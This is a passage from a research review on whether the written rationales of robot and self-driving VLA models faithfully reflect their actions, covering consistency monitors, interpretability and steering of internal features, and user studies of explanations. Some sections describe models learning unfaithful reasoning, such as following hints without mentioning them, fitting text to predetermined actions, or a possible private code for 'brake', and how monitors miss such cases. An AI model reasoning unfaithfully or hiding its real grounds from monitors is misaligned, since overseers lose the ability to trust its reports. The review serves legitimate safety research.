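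A real robot would need a learned model to predict what its actions will do. *Verify2Act* (2026) tested one on a robot that arranges blocks, using a check that compares the predicted result with a person's goal. With a good predictor, every plan the robot carried out had passed the check and was correct. With a weaker predictor, 38% of plans didn't pass within the allowed number of tries, and the robot carried them out anyway. Those plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the plans that had passed, so passing the check no longer meant a plan was more likely to succeed.

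GPT-4o is another weak point because it sometimes misjudges whether the gripper is holding an object, especially when something blocks the view. Each answer also takes 7 to 10 seconds, but Wu and colleagues ran the queries in the background and report an average of 347 milliseconds per step.

The paper describes its aim as faithfulness, but it measures reasoning-action consistency, which is whether the outcome matches the plan. The filter does give the text some influence on the robot. If someone changed "pick up the soup" to "pick up the butter", GPT-4o would reject the sequences that ended with the soup, even if the policy had ignored the change. The written step would then partly explain why the robot carried out this sequence rather than one of the other nine, but not why the policy generated those ten.

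### Checking a car's rationales before its trajectories

A moving car can't undo one trajectory to try another, but it can raise an alarm when its text and trajectory disagree. Priyadershi and Frtunikj had proposed monitoring changes in the rationale. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) instead treat the rationale as a specification of what the trajectory should do. This makes sense only if the rationale is right, so they first checked whether it was.

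DriveAlignBench is a released dataset of 150 pairs of rationale and trajectory, collected by running Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim on scenes reconstructed from real drives. Annotators judged each rationale without looking at the trajectory. They counted it as reliable if its claims were true of the scene, the manoeuvre it stated was safe and its reasons supported that manoeuvre.

Of the 150 rationales, 50 were unreliable. Forty-three of those contained a claim that the images didn't support, such as that a vehicle was ahead when it was in the next lane. Seven called for an unsafe action, such as moving left to overtake with a car coming the other way, and six were illogical. Some had more than one of these faults.

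Rationales for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42 cases, compared with 61 of 75 for staying in the lane and 40 of 52 for following another vehicle. A lane change depends on the layout of the lanes and on gaps in traffic, which are harder to see than a car straight ahead. Yu and colleagues chose the pairs for variety, so these rates aren't estimates for ordinary driving. One annotator labelled most of the pairs, and a second agreed on the reliability of nine out of ten of those that both had labelled.

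The annotators then checked whether the trajectory carried out the manoeuvre stated in each of the 100 reliable rationales. In 26 cases it didn't. These include trajectories that left out the manoeuvre, did the opposite, or fell well short of it, for example by slowing when the text called for a full stop.

### Why the monitor needs to know where the lane is

A person can see on a map whether a car has changed lanes, but a program that receives only the planned positions can easily get this wrong. In one of the reliable pairs, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because a rubbish bin stuck out into its lane. The trajectory did move left relative to the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road curved right, the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the line along which the car had been pointing, and a program measuring from that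 line could wrongly report a contradiction.

The same effect probably explains some of the left-right mismatches that Manalu and colleagues counted, because they checked only where each trajectory ended.

Yu and colleagues built three monitors. The first turns the text and the trajectory into labels from a fixed list and checks whether they match, in the style of NVIDIA's consistency reward. The second uses an AI model to grade how well the rationale agrees with the planned positions and speeds, on a scale from 1 to 5, and flags a mismatch if the grade is 1 or 2. The third, the lane-aware monitor, also gives the model the car's distance from the centre of its lane, taken from a detailed map.

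To compare them, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real inconsistencies that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect monitor and low if either precision or recall is low. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the grader, there were 26 inconsistencies to find, and the lane-aware monitor raised 25 alarms, of which 21 were correct. Its precision was 0.84 and its recall 0.81, for an F1 of 0.82.

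| Grader | F1 without lane data | F1 with lane data | False alarms without and with lane data (of 74) | Typical delay with lane data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 28 and 16 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 16 and 7 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 15 and 4 | Not measured |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 28 and 22 | 0.10 s |

Lane data helped every grader, mainly by removing false alarms on curves. A small model with lane data did better than a leading model without it. Many of the remaining errors involve other vehicles. Judging "keep distance to the lead vehicle" requires the gap between the two cars, but the grader receives only one car's movement.

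The label-matching monitor had an F1 of 0.38, lower than the 0.41 that a monitor would get by raising the alarm every time (precision 0.26, recall 1). If NVIDIA's consistency reward makes similar errors, models trained with it learn partly from wrong grades. But this comparison may understate the reward's accuracy, because Yu and colleagues had to reconstruct the procedure from its published description. And if Alpamayo 1.5 had been trained with such a reward, the remaining mismatches would tend to be the ones that label matching can't detect.

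Speed is also an obstacle. Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second, and of the AI graders only Jev, which returns probabilities for the possible grades instead of writing text, comes close to that pace. Checking every plan may be unnecessary, since each one overlaps with the next. Raising the alarm only after two mismatches in a row increased Qwen3.5-4B's precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but reduced its recall from 0.88 to 0.60.

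### Mismatches and unsafe plans

The annotators also judged whether each trajectory would create a hazard if the car followed it. The results below are for the 100 pairs with reliable rationales.

| Text and trajectory | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| Consistent | 2 | 72 | 3% |

If safety were unrelated to consistency, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in a thousand times. The size of the difference is much less certain, because only nine trajectories were unsafe. Seven of those nine were inconsistent, and the lane-aware monitor flagged all seven, whichever model did the grading. But even with the best grader, 18 of the monitor's 25 alarms were for safe trajectories. That might be acceptable if an alarm only saves the plan for an engineer to review, but it would be dangerous for a car to brake hard at every alarm.

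Yu and colleagues also searched 117 dangerous or unusual scenes for unsafe trajectories with reliable rationales and found 15, of which ten were inconsistent and five consistent. The monitors with AI graders flagged 7 to 10 of the 15, and the lane data made no clear difference here.

A plan that matches its rationale can still be unsafe because the text leaves out most of what makes a manoeuvre safe. "Slow down for the pedestrian" doesn't specify how hard to brake, so a car can follow it by braking gently and still reach the crossing too soon. A nudge to the left can also match the text but pass too close to a cyclist the rationale never mentioned.

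A worse case occurs when an unreliable rationale and the trajectory share a mistake. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, it may write that the road is clear and drive on. A consistency monitor would raise no alarm, because the text and trajectory agree. If the text calls for overtaking into oncoming traffic, a trajectory that follows it is dangerous. Eight of the 50 pairs with unreliable rationales had unsafe trajectories, and the researchers left those pairs out when they tested the monitors. A monitor in a real car would have to handle such pairs without an annotator to identify the unreliable rationales.

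Nobody has yet connected these alarms to a car's controls, so we don't know whether braking, replanning or handing over to a simpler system after an alarm would prevent more crashes than it caused.

### More faithful, or only better matched

Pinocchio's reward has the same weakness as Alpamayo's consistency reward, because a model can earn it by writing text that fits what it was going to do anyway. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point about small language models trained on artificial tasks. Researchers can't distinguish a consistent chain of reasoning from an explanation made up afterwards unless they alter a step and look at what follows.

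Some rewards aim at influence directly. Foutter and colleagues tried two of them. One paid the model when its own text made its trajectory more probable than the image alone did:

log π(a | o, z) − log π(a | o)

The other reward was given when the trajectory was more probable after the model's own text than after text for a different manoeuvre. The model trained with the first reward passed every check in 25.0% of German scenes, a lower share than before RL. The model trained with the second passed in 43.9%, about the same as the model rewarded for ADE alone.

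The checks measure agreement, and a model can depend heavily on its text without passing them, so these results don't show that rewarding influence fails. The first reward, for instance, would reinforce a private code in which some odd phrase meant "brake". The paper reports no test in which someone edited the trained models' text, so we can't tell whether either of these rewards produced a model more faithful than Pinocchio's.

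Results from language models are somewhat encouraging. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded reasoning that was informative about the output and penalised changes in the output that a given piece of reasoning led to. They found that the reasoning then affected the final answer more often. *CRoS* (2026) rewards the reasoning's causal contribution to the answer only when the answer is correct, so a model earns no such reward for following bad reasoning to a wrong answer.

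Ordinary RL can make a model's words and actions agree less. Jia and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. It learned to follow the hints, including the wrong ones, and seldom mentioned them. When the researchers changed the training to control how information from the prompt reached the answer, the reasoning became more faithful. A driving model could use the car's speed and past positions as a similar shortcut.

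Tests of two Alpamayo models by Manalu and colleagues suggest that text can influence a car's trajectory without reliably matching it. The text had more influence in Alpamayo 1.5 than in Alpamayo-R1, which had no RL, but neither model's trajectory reliably ended on the side the text stated. Curved roads make the second result uncertain, and the models differ in ways other than RL. If the pattern holds up, RL gave the text more influence over where the car went without making the text a more accurate description of it.

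*Position* (2026), an argument about language models, proposes a stricter kind of agreement that developers could also use in training. The model's reasoning has to match what it does in altered versions of a situation as well as in the original. If a car's rationale for braking is a pedestrian, the car should stop braking when someone removes the pedestrian from the images, and keep braking when someone removes a parked van that the rationale didn't mention. To pass this test, a model has to state the right cause for its next movement as well as describe the movement accurately. It could still pass without using its text if something else caused both the text and the movement.

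Researchers could test whether the Pinocchio reward makes the model's text more faithful by using the edit from the definition of strict faithfulness. In a few hundred scenes where a right turn is possible, they would replace "keep to the lane" with "turn right" in the text of the model before and after training with the reward, and use a paraphrase as the control. Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions impractical as a training objective, but Manalu and colleagues have shown that they are manageable as a test. If the trained model turned right much more often than the original, the reward would have made the text more faithful. If both kept to the lane equally often, the reward would only have taught the model to describe its plans better.

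## Reading and steering features inside the policy

Researchers can easily edit a rationale because it is made of words. To change a feature inside the policy, such as one for a closed gripper, they first have to find it in the policy's activity, which is thousands of unlabelled numbers.

### How a policy holds information

Most VLA models are transformers, which turn each input token, such as an image patch or a piece of the instruction, into a vector. Every layer then adds to each vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the vision-language backbone of π0.5, the residual stream has 2,048 numbers per token and passes through 18 layers. A smaller action expert, also with 18 layers, uses the backbone's stored keys and values to generate movements, much as in Alpamayo. OpenVLA has no separate expert, so its language model generates the action tokens itself.

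A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number. The simplest way to read a network would be to study one neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and represents three properties:

| Property | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper closed | 1 | 0 |
| Arm rising | 0 | 1 |
| Gripper above an object | 0.6 | 0.8 |

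If neuron 2 is active, the arm may be rising or the gripper may be above an object. Large networks also seem to represent more properties than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. A property therefore usually corresponds to a direction across many neurons.

### Splitting the activity into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition by expressing each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. *Llama Scope* (2024), a project on language models, gives the standard form. If h is the network's vector, z the list of feature activations and ĥ the reconstruction, then

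z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The SAE learns the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the loss

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, so every active feature adds to the loss, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Most SAE studies of robot policies drop the penalty and instead keep only the largest activations, typically 64 or 100 of them.

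Take the three directions above as the dictionary, set the offsets to zero and keep only the largest activation. For the vector h = (1, 2), the encoder calculates

gripper closed: 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1

arm rising: 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2

gripper above an object: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

The sparse code is z = (0, 0, 2.2), and the decoder turns it into 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). The squared error is 0.32² + 0.24² = 0.16, or 3.2% of the squared length of h.

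A researcher would conclude from this code that the gripper is above an object, but a closed gripper (1) and a rising arm (2) would add up to exactly the same vector. The SAE is trained to use few features, and the description it produces may not be the one the rest of the network depends on. Researchers also have to name the features themselves.

To steer the network, researchers add a multiple α of a feature's direction d to the vector:

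h′ = h + αd

If d really stands for "gripper above an object", a larger α should make the robot behave as if it were already in position.

### Neurons for "fast" and "slow"

In September 2025, Häon, Stocking and colleagues tried a method that needs no SAE and therefore no extra robot data. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* describes how they worked with the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

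FFN(x) = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + f₃(x)w₃ + …

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is a fixed "value vector" that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Value vectors have the same format as the network's final output, so the researchers could use each one to rank the tokens in the vocabulary. The top tokens for one neuron in PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, included "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

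The researchers counted a neuron as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common. By this fairly generous test, patterns were about as frequent after robot training as before, even though the trained policy outputs only actions. They then grouped neurons whose top tokens related to an idea such as "fast", "slow" or "up", and held their activations at a fixed value while the robot worked.

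They tested this on OpenVLA in ten simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each task for every setting. The gripper moved 27.7% farther on average with the "fast" neurons amplified than with the "slow" ones, and up to 148.5% farther in some settings. The standardised effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so the difference was large in some settings and practically absent in others. The comparison is between two interventions, so it doesn't measure how much either one changed the robot's normal speed.

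Häon and colleagues tested steering on a real UR5 arm with π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates action tokens. They first fine-tuned it on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without mentioning either in the instructions. Amplifying the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths over ten attempts, and amplifying the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. Amplifying the "high", "fast" or random neurons had little effect. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the researchers recorded what the steered policy would have done, so we don't know from this test whether a robot steered towards "slow" would have finished the task.

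The names are a weak point of the method because they come from words rather than behaviour. Häon and colleagues note that the same group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) had trouble getting the method to work. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, they amplified neurons for "red" or "yellow" in π0.5 while a real arm followed the instruction "Approach the chips." With ten attempts per condition, the results overlapped with those from amplifying random neurons. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

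### General and memorised features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA and named the features by watching what the robot was doing when each one became active. They matched each feature's activation to the camera images from an episode (one recorded attempt at a task), then looked up the episodes in which the feature was most active. They judged 95 of a random sample of 120 features to have a recognisable meaning.

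A recognisable feature isn't necessarily useful in new situations. Some features activated briefly at the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many tasks. Others stayed active through most of one episode or a few episodes in the same scene, and the researchers called these memorised. They labelled 15 clear examples of each type by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier used how often a feature switches on per episode, the share of episodes in which it appears, how strongly it activates, and how long it stays active.

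| Policy and data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 (2.6%) | 6,987 (97.4%) |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 (10.8%) | 5,930 (89.2%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 (0.4%) | 9,347 (99.6%) |

LIBERO has few scenes, while the DROID sample covers 1,545 tasks in real surroundings. Swann and colleagues conclude that more varied training data leads to more general features. This is plausible, but they trained a separate classifier for each dataset, which may explain part of the difference between the two.

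The counts probably exaggerate memorisation, because the classifier mislabelled features that switch on only once per episode. One such feature responded to grasping a lid and appeared in 116 of the 135 episodes with "lid" in the instruction, across different lids and scenes, but the classifier labelled it memorised. The classifier was right on at least 96.7% of the hand-labelled examples, but the researchers had left out ambiguous features and used some of the same measurements to choose the labels.

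Some of the memorisation may also come from the SAE. The LIBERO data contains 1,693 episodes, and each backbone SAE has 2,048 features, so it could assign a separate feature to nearly every episode. Swann and colleagues trained seven SAEs from different random starting points and found that the most active features in an example episode reappeared with similar timing. This is good evidence that those features don't depend on one random starting point, but it covers only a few features, and all seven SAEs were trained on the same episodes.

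Their steering results are easier to interpret. One general feature was active when the gripper lined up above an object before a grasp. When they amplified it in three simulated tasks, the robot moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Another feature was active while the robot carried an object to its destination. Amplifying it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

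These results fit the features' names well, but they are demonstrations on a few tasks, judged from paths and videos, without a success rate. Many other features with clear activation patterns had weak or unpredictable effects. Strongly amplifying randomly chosen features in the first layer of the action expert also moved the gripper a long way. Movement alone therefore can't confirm a feature's name, because strong enough amplification can put the network into a state it would never reach on its own. The hovering is better evidence because it matched a specific prediction the researchers had made.

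Swann and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that a feature is not guaranteed to correspond to a single concept. Other researchers have started to use their measurements anyway. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) combines them with three others to compare VLA models with models that also predict future images.

### A good reconstruction can still break the robot

An SAE's reconstruction of a model's activity always leaves something out. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that the original activity can be recovered exactly from the features only if the reconstruction error is zero. To find out how much the missing part matters, Jin and colleagues replaced a policy's activity with the reconstruction while the robot worked.

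Using the SAE's reconstruction in layer 16 of OpenVLA reduced the success rate from 68% to zero, even though the SAE captured 99.9% of the variation. A small error can change one of the seven tokens in an OpenVLA movement, and the errors add up over time. Failed attempts usually ended with the arm almost motionless. π0.5, which generates continuous movements, succeeded at least 95% of the time with the reconstruction in any of the layers tested.

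π0.5 can also fail if the SAE loses the wrong details. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, averaged the activity over the 50 positions at which the action expert plans its movements. The SAE reproduced over 95% of the variation, but success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The average no longer distinguished between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Swann and colleagues also average over tokens, though they steer by adding a direction to the original activity, so the robot never has to work from the averaged version.

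Jin and colleagues avoided the problem in a similar way. When they changed the feature activations from z to z′, they added only the resulting difference to the network:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Whatever the SAE fails to capture stays in h. This protects the robot from reconstruction errors, but the policy may depend on something in the uncaptured part that examining the features would not reveal.

### Switching features off

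Jin and colleagues chose which features to test by first identifying important moments in a task, without using the policy's internal activity. A program found points where the gripper's path bends and grouped similar ones, such as the moment of release, across many attempts. The researchers then ranked features by whether their activation spiked, rose or fell at those points. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote short descriptions of these moments for OpenVLA, but the ranking did not use them. Jin and colleagues say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

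They switched off one feature at a time and measured the success rate in simulation. The table compares the results for features matched to events, the most active features overall, and random features.

| Part of the policy | No change | Matched to events | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
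| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, features matched to events mattered more than other features. In the π0.5 backbone, no single feature mattered much, probably because several features carry the same information. But switching off 16 random features at once in the backbone's first layer reduced success on one set of tasks from 97.8% to 8%.

The zeros in the last row mainly show that the action expert is fragile. The robot failed whether the experimenters removed features matched to events or the most active ones, and in one published example the arm became unstable and stayed that way until time ran out. The zeros are therefore not strong evidence that the removed features explain particular movements, since the robot may need those features to work at all.

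Jin and colleagues also found that features chosen for one task were about as important for another. This suggests that many of these features are involved in movements the tasks share, so they are unlikely to be memories of a single episode.

Small changes were more informative than switching features off. The researchers increased a feature's activation by half in the action expert and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. The lift rose by 6.1 cm in one task and 7.2 cm in another, and all 50 attempts succeeded. However, the feature behind the 6.1 cm increase came from the random group. It can be used to control height, but no one would have found it from its ranking or name.

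In an experiment with a real robot arm and red and yellow chips, suppressing features in the expert's last layer kept the gripper farther from the chips named in the instruction, but the researchers couldn't reliably make the arm choose the other colour. They limited the strength of their changes to avoid sudden large movements that could injure someone.

Results like these are a problem for methods applied only to the language backbone. In π0.5, a backbone feature can affect the arm only through the keys and values that the expert uses. Changing the output of the backbone's last layer has no effect, because the policy discards it.

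### Reading and controlling a chosen property

If researchers already know which property they want to find, they can train a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the property from the network's activity:

p = w·x + b

Here x is the activity averaged over all tokens, w is a learned direction and p is the prediction. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labelled examples, but the labels define what it predicts and can be used to measure its accuracy. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained probes on OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. They explained 81 to 100% of the variation in the gripper's position, but considerably less of the variation in the next movement.

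The same direction can serve for steering. If the prediction is above a chosen limit L, the smallest change to x that brings it down to the limit is

u = (L − p) w / ‖w‖²

For example, take w = (3, 4), a prediction of 15 and a limit of 10. Then u = −5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers the prediction by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If the prediction is already within the limit, the method changes nothing, so it disturbs the network less than a constant push would.

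Buurmeijer and colleagues steered features inside π0.5 to influence how the robot held an object and which object it picked up. They ran 100 simulated attempts for the wine bottle test and 50 attempts per method on a real arm for the others.

| Method | Bottle held at its base | Mug held by its handle | Banana picked, not fork | Glass bowl picked, not plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 28% | 14% | 52% | 48% |
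| Different instruction | 40% | 46% | 40% | 62% |
| Value vectors | 3% | 38% | 64% | 94% |
| Probe-based steering | 73% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

Häon and colleagues' value vectors worked well for the bowls but backfired for the bottle. Probe-based steering did best in all four tests and added only about 1% to the computing time. Directly restricting the arm's commands also worked well for a simple limit on how high it lifts an object, so that kind of control doesn't require access to the network's activity.

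The method guarantees that the probe's prediction reaches the target, but not that the robot does what was intended. In about a quarter of the bottle and mug attempts, the robot still used the wrong grip. Although the name "banana" is fixed in advance, the probe may have learned something that usually accompanies picking the banana, such as reaching towards a particular place. Grant and colleagues raise the same objection to steering in general, because an object usually appears in the same place in the training data.

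### Information the policy holds but doesn't use

A probe can detect a property that has no effect on the robot's movements. For example, the camera image shows the colour of the table, so a probe could probably recover it from the network's activity, even if the robot moves the same way whatever the colour.

Grant and colleagues found something similar for instructions. Probes on the late layers identified, with over 99% accuracy, which type of instruction each policy had received. But OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous movements, still succeeded 96% of the time when given an empty instruction on a set of tasks in which the scene makes the goal fairly obvious. π0.5 carried out a task in 29 of 30 attempts when instructed not to.

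A policy may use the instruction in some scenes but not in others. In scenes that allow several goals, an empty instruction cut π0.5's success rate from 92.6% to 5.8%. A probe would detect the instruction whether or not the policy uses it, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show when the instruction matters.

Steering is a better test of influence than probing, but if adding a direction changes the movement, that only shows the network can respond to the direction. It may not do so in normal operation. To find out whether it does, researchers also need to remove the property the direction represents and check that the behaviour disappears while the rest of the policy still works.

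A probe can still be a useful warning signal. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla used signals from π0.5's action expert to predict failures, and the confidence of a probe for movement direction seemed to be the best predictor. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts SAE features by whether they are associated with success or a particular type of failure. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* uses a few successful and failed attempts to find patterns of activity linked to success, then steers the policy towards them. Engineers could use any of these methods to catch or prevent failures without knowing why the policy fails.

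### Copying one task's activity into another

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLA models and linked the SAEs' features to 79 concepts by comparing each feature's activation in tasks that involve a concept with its activation in tasks that don't. Switching off a single feature made no difference for 28 to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. For their main test of memorisation, they therefore replaced all the activity at certain layers.

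Experimenters recorded a policy's activity during one task and copied it into the action expert while the robot had a different scene and instruction. In 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5's movements resembled the recorded task more than the current one 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties. The rates for two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, were 52.1% and 57.0%. On a real arm, π0.5 performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the experimenters moved the object 10–15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 attempts.

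Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies store movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The copying experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers. They overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers, at every position that encodes a movement, so hardly any computation was left to take the new scene into account. On the real arm, they also reused the random noise from the recorded attempt. This comes close to playing back the recorded commands, so we would expect the arm to miss a moved object. Without the copied activity, the same policy went to the moved object.

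A cited benchmark gives better evidence of memorisation by changing the scene without altering the network. Small shifts in object positions reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time.

The copying method is more informative when it compares different parts of a network. In SmolVLA, copying activity into the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while copying it into the language backbone usually made the arm stall. In four of the five models, editing the backbone at the positions of the instruction made the policy pursue the right goal without any instruction, but random edits of the same kind did not. It therefore seems that the backbone provides the goal and the action expert provides the details of the movement.

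Grant and colleagues acknowledge that copied activity can put a network into an unnatural state. When they used random vectors of the same size as a check, the simulated robot failed and did not imitate the recorded task, so the direction of the change clearly matters. However, a policy could still respond to an artificial combination of scene and activity in a way it never would in normal use.

### Little evidence from driving models

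All of these experiments used robot arms, as did the six earlier studies that Grant and colleagues compare with their own. None examined a driving model such as Alpamayo or ORION, so it is still unknown whether a recognisable "pedestrian" feature in such a model makes the car brake.

The robot results suggest how to test whether Alpamayo uses a pedestrian feature when it brakes. As in π0.5, removing one such feature from the backbone might change nothing because other features hold the same information. Removing a feature from the expert might stop the car from braking only because it can no longer drive properly. The test therefore needs scenes with a pedestrian, scenes with a red light and empty roads. If the feature represents pedestrians and the car uses it, removing it should stop the car from braking for the pedestrian but not for the light, and adding it on an empty road should make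 the car slow down. Changes of the same size in random directions should have neither effect.

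## What people learn from the explanations

A passenger has only the text and the car's motion to judge by, and can't edit the car's rationale or suppress one of its features. Researchers have used four ways to measure what people get from such explanations, and the table applies each one to a car that has just braked at a crossing.

| Outcome | Question for the passenger | Has a correct answer? |
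|---|---|---|
| Liking | How satisfied are you with the explanation? | No |
| Trust | Would you rely on this car? | No |
| Prediction | What will the car do at the next crossing? | Yes |
| Noticing errors | Was the decision, or the explanation, wrong? | Yes |

Researchers can tell whether someone understands the system only by asking them to predict what it will do or to notice its errors, because those are the only answers researchers can check. Even when people do this well, the explanation may not be faithful to how the system made its decision, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system that highlights words.

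### Satisfaction, trust and the feeling of understanding

People's satisfaction with a robot's explanations is hard to measure separately from their trust in the robot. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), participants rated both for a robot that explained how it avoided obstacles, and the two ratings correlated at 0.949. One rating therefore accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other, and the two questionnaires may have measured a single general impression of the robot.

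Some studies ask people how well they think they understand a system. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text from a language model to visualisations of an AI's decisions raised perceived understanding and perceived trust. But people can also feel well informed by a false explanation, so these ratings should be grouped with measures of liking and trust rather than measures of actual understanding.

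*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found no significant difference in trust between a language-model planner that explained its plans and one that didn't. Whether the plans were correct seemed to matter more. The paper suggests that the explanations may have revealed the planner's limits. If so, average trust could stay the same while people learned to trust the good plans more and the bad ones less. That would be useful, but a trust questionnaire can't detect it.

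### Wrong explanations for identical driving

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a self-driving car drives well but gives inaccurate explanations. The researchers made videos of a car in the CARLA simulator, with explanations they had written shown on the dashboard and played aloud. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was that it was braking because of a pedestrian. A second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist. A third gave the wrong action as well, that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

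The 232 participants, all in the United States and mostly young, each watched nine driving scenes in all three versions. The car drove the same way in every version of a scene. After each video, participants rated the car and said whether they would rely on it or take control in that situation.

| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
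| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All these differences are far too large to be due to chance. Satisfaction and confidence fell by nearly another half point when doing what the third version stated would have made the car crash.

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people lost confidence in a car's driving when the driving hadn't changed, but the reaction may have been reasonable. If a car's explanation mislabels a pedestrian as a cyclist, a passenger has some reason to doubt the car's perception. That reason would be weaker if the car used a separate model to generate explanations, as in the system Kim and colleagues built in 2018, because that model's mistakes needn't affect the driving.

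The study had no version without explanations, so we can't tell whether an accurate explanation made people more comfortable than no explanation would have. The choice to rely on the car was also hypothetical, because participants watched videos and had no controls.

More importantly, anyone could spot these errors by looking at the road, whereas an unfaithful rationale can match what is on the road. If a car was already slowing and its planner ignored the pedestrian, the study would still have counted "slow down for the pedestrian" as accurate. The study therefore shows that people respond negatively to ungrounded explanations, but it can't show how they react to unfaithful ones.

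Kaufman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Koo and colleagues, in which drivers preferred to be told only the reason for the car's action but drove more safely when told both the action and the reason.

### Predicting an agent's next move

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured both how much people liked the explanations and how well they could predict the agents' behavior. In a simulated building after a disaster, an engineer cleared rubble and a medic treated victims. The engineer followed one of several strategies. Under "Rescue" it cleared rubble as soon as it found some, and under "Search" it explored every room first. A single move, such as going east, could fit either strategy.

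The researchers trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to copy the agent's behaviour. They then had a language model explain each move using the questions and answers that led to it. For example, if the questions were only about unexplored rooms even though rubble was visible, the language model could infer that the agent was searching.

The study compared explanations that a language model wrote from the tree's questions with three alternatives. In the first, the model received examples of the agent's past situations and moves instead of the tree's questions. The second presented the tree's questions in a fixed template, and a human expert wrote the third. The 29 participants, all university students, predicted the agent's next move first without an explanation and then with one.

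The odds of a correct prediction with the tree-based explanations were 4.0 times the odds with no explanation, 14.2 times the odds with the explanations based on past moves, and 18.1 times the odds with the template. These ratios imply that people predicted worse with the past-move and template explanations than with none, although the paper doesn't report a test of that comparison.

Yet participants liked the explanations based on past moves about as much as the tree-based ones. In interviews, some said they knew an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other agent. The language model had a similar bias. Without the tree, its explanations tended to be based on the assumption that any agent in a disaster would rescue people as soon as possible, so they gave sensible reasons for a strategy the agent wasn't following.

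An accurate account of a decision can be useless to someone who can't interpret it. The template contained the same questions and answers as the successful explanations and added no guesses by a language model, but people couldn't use it.

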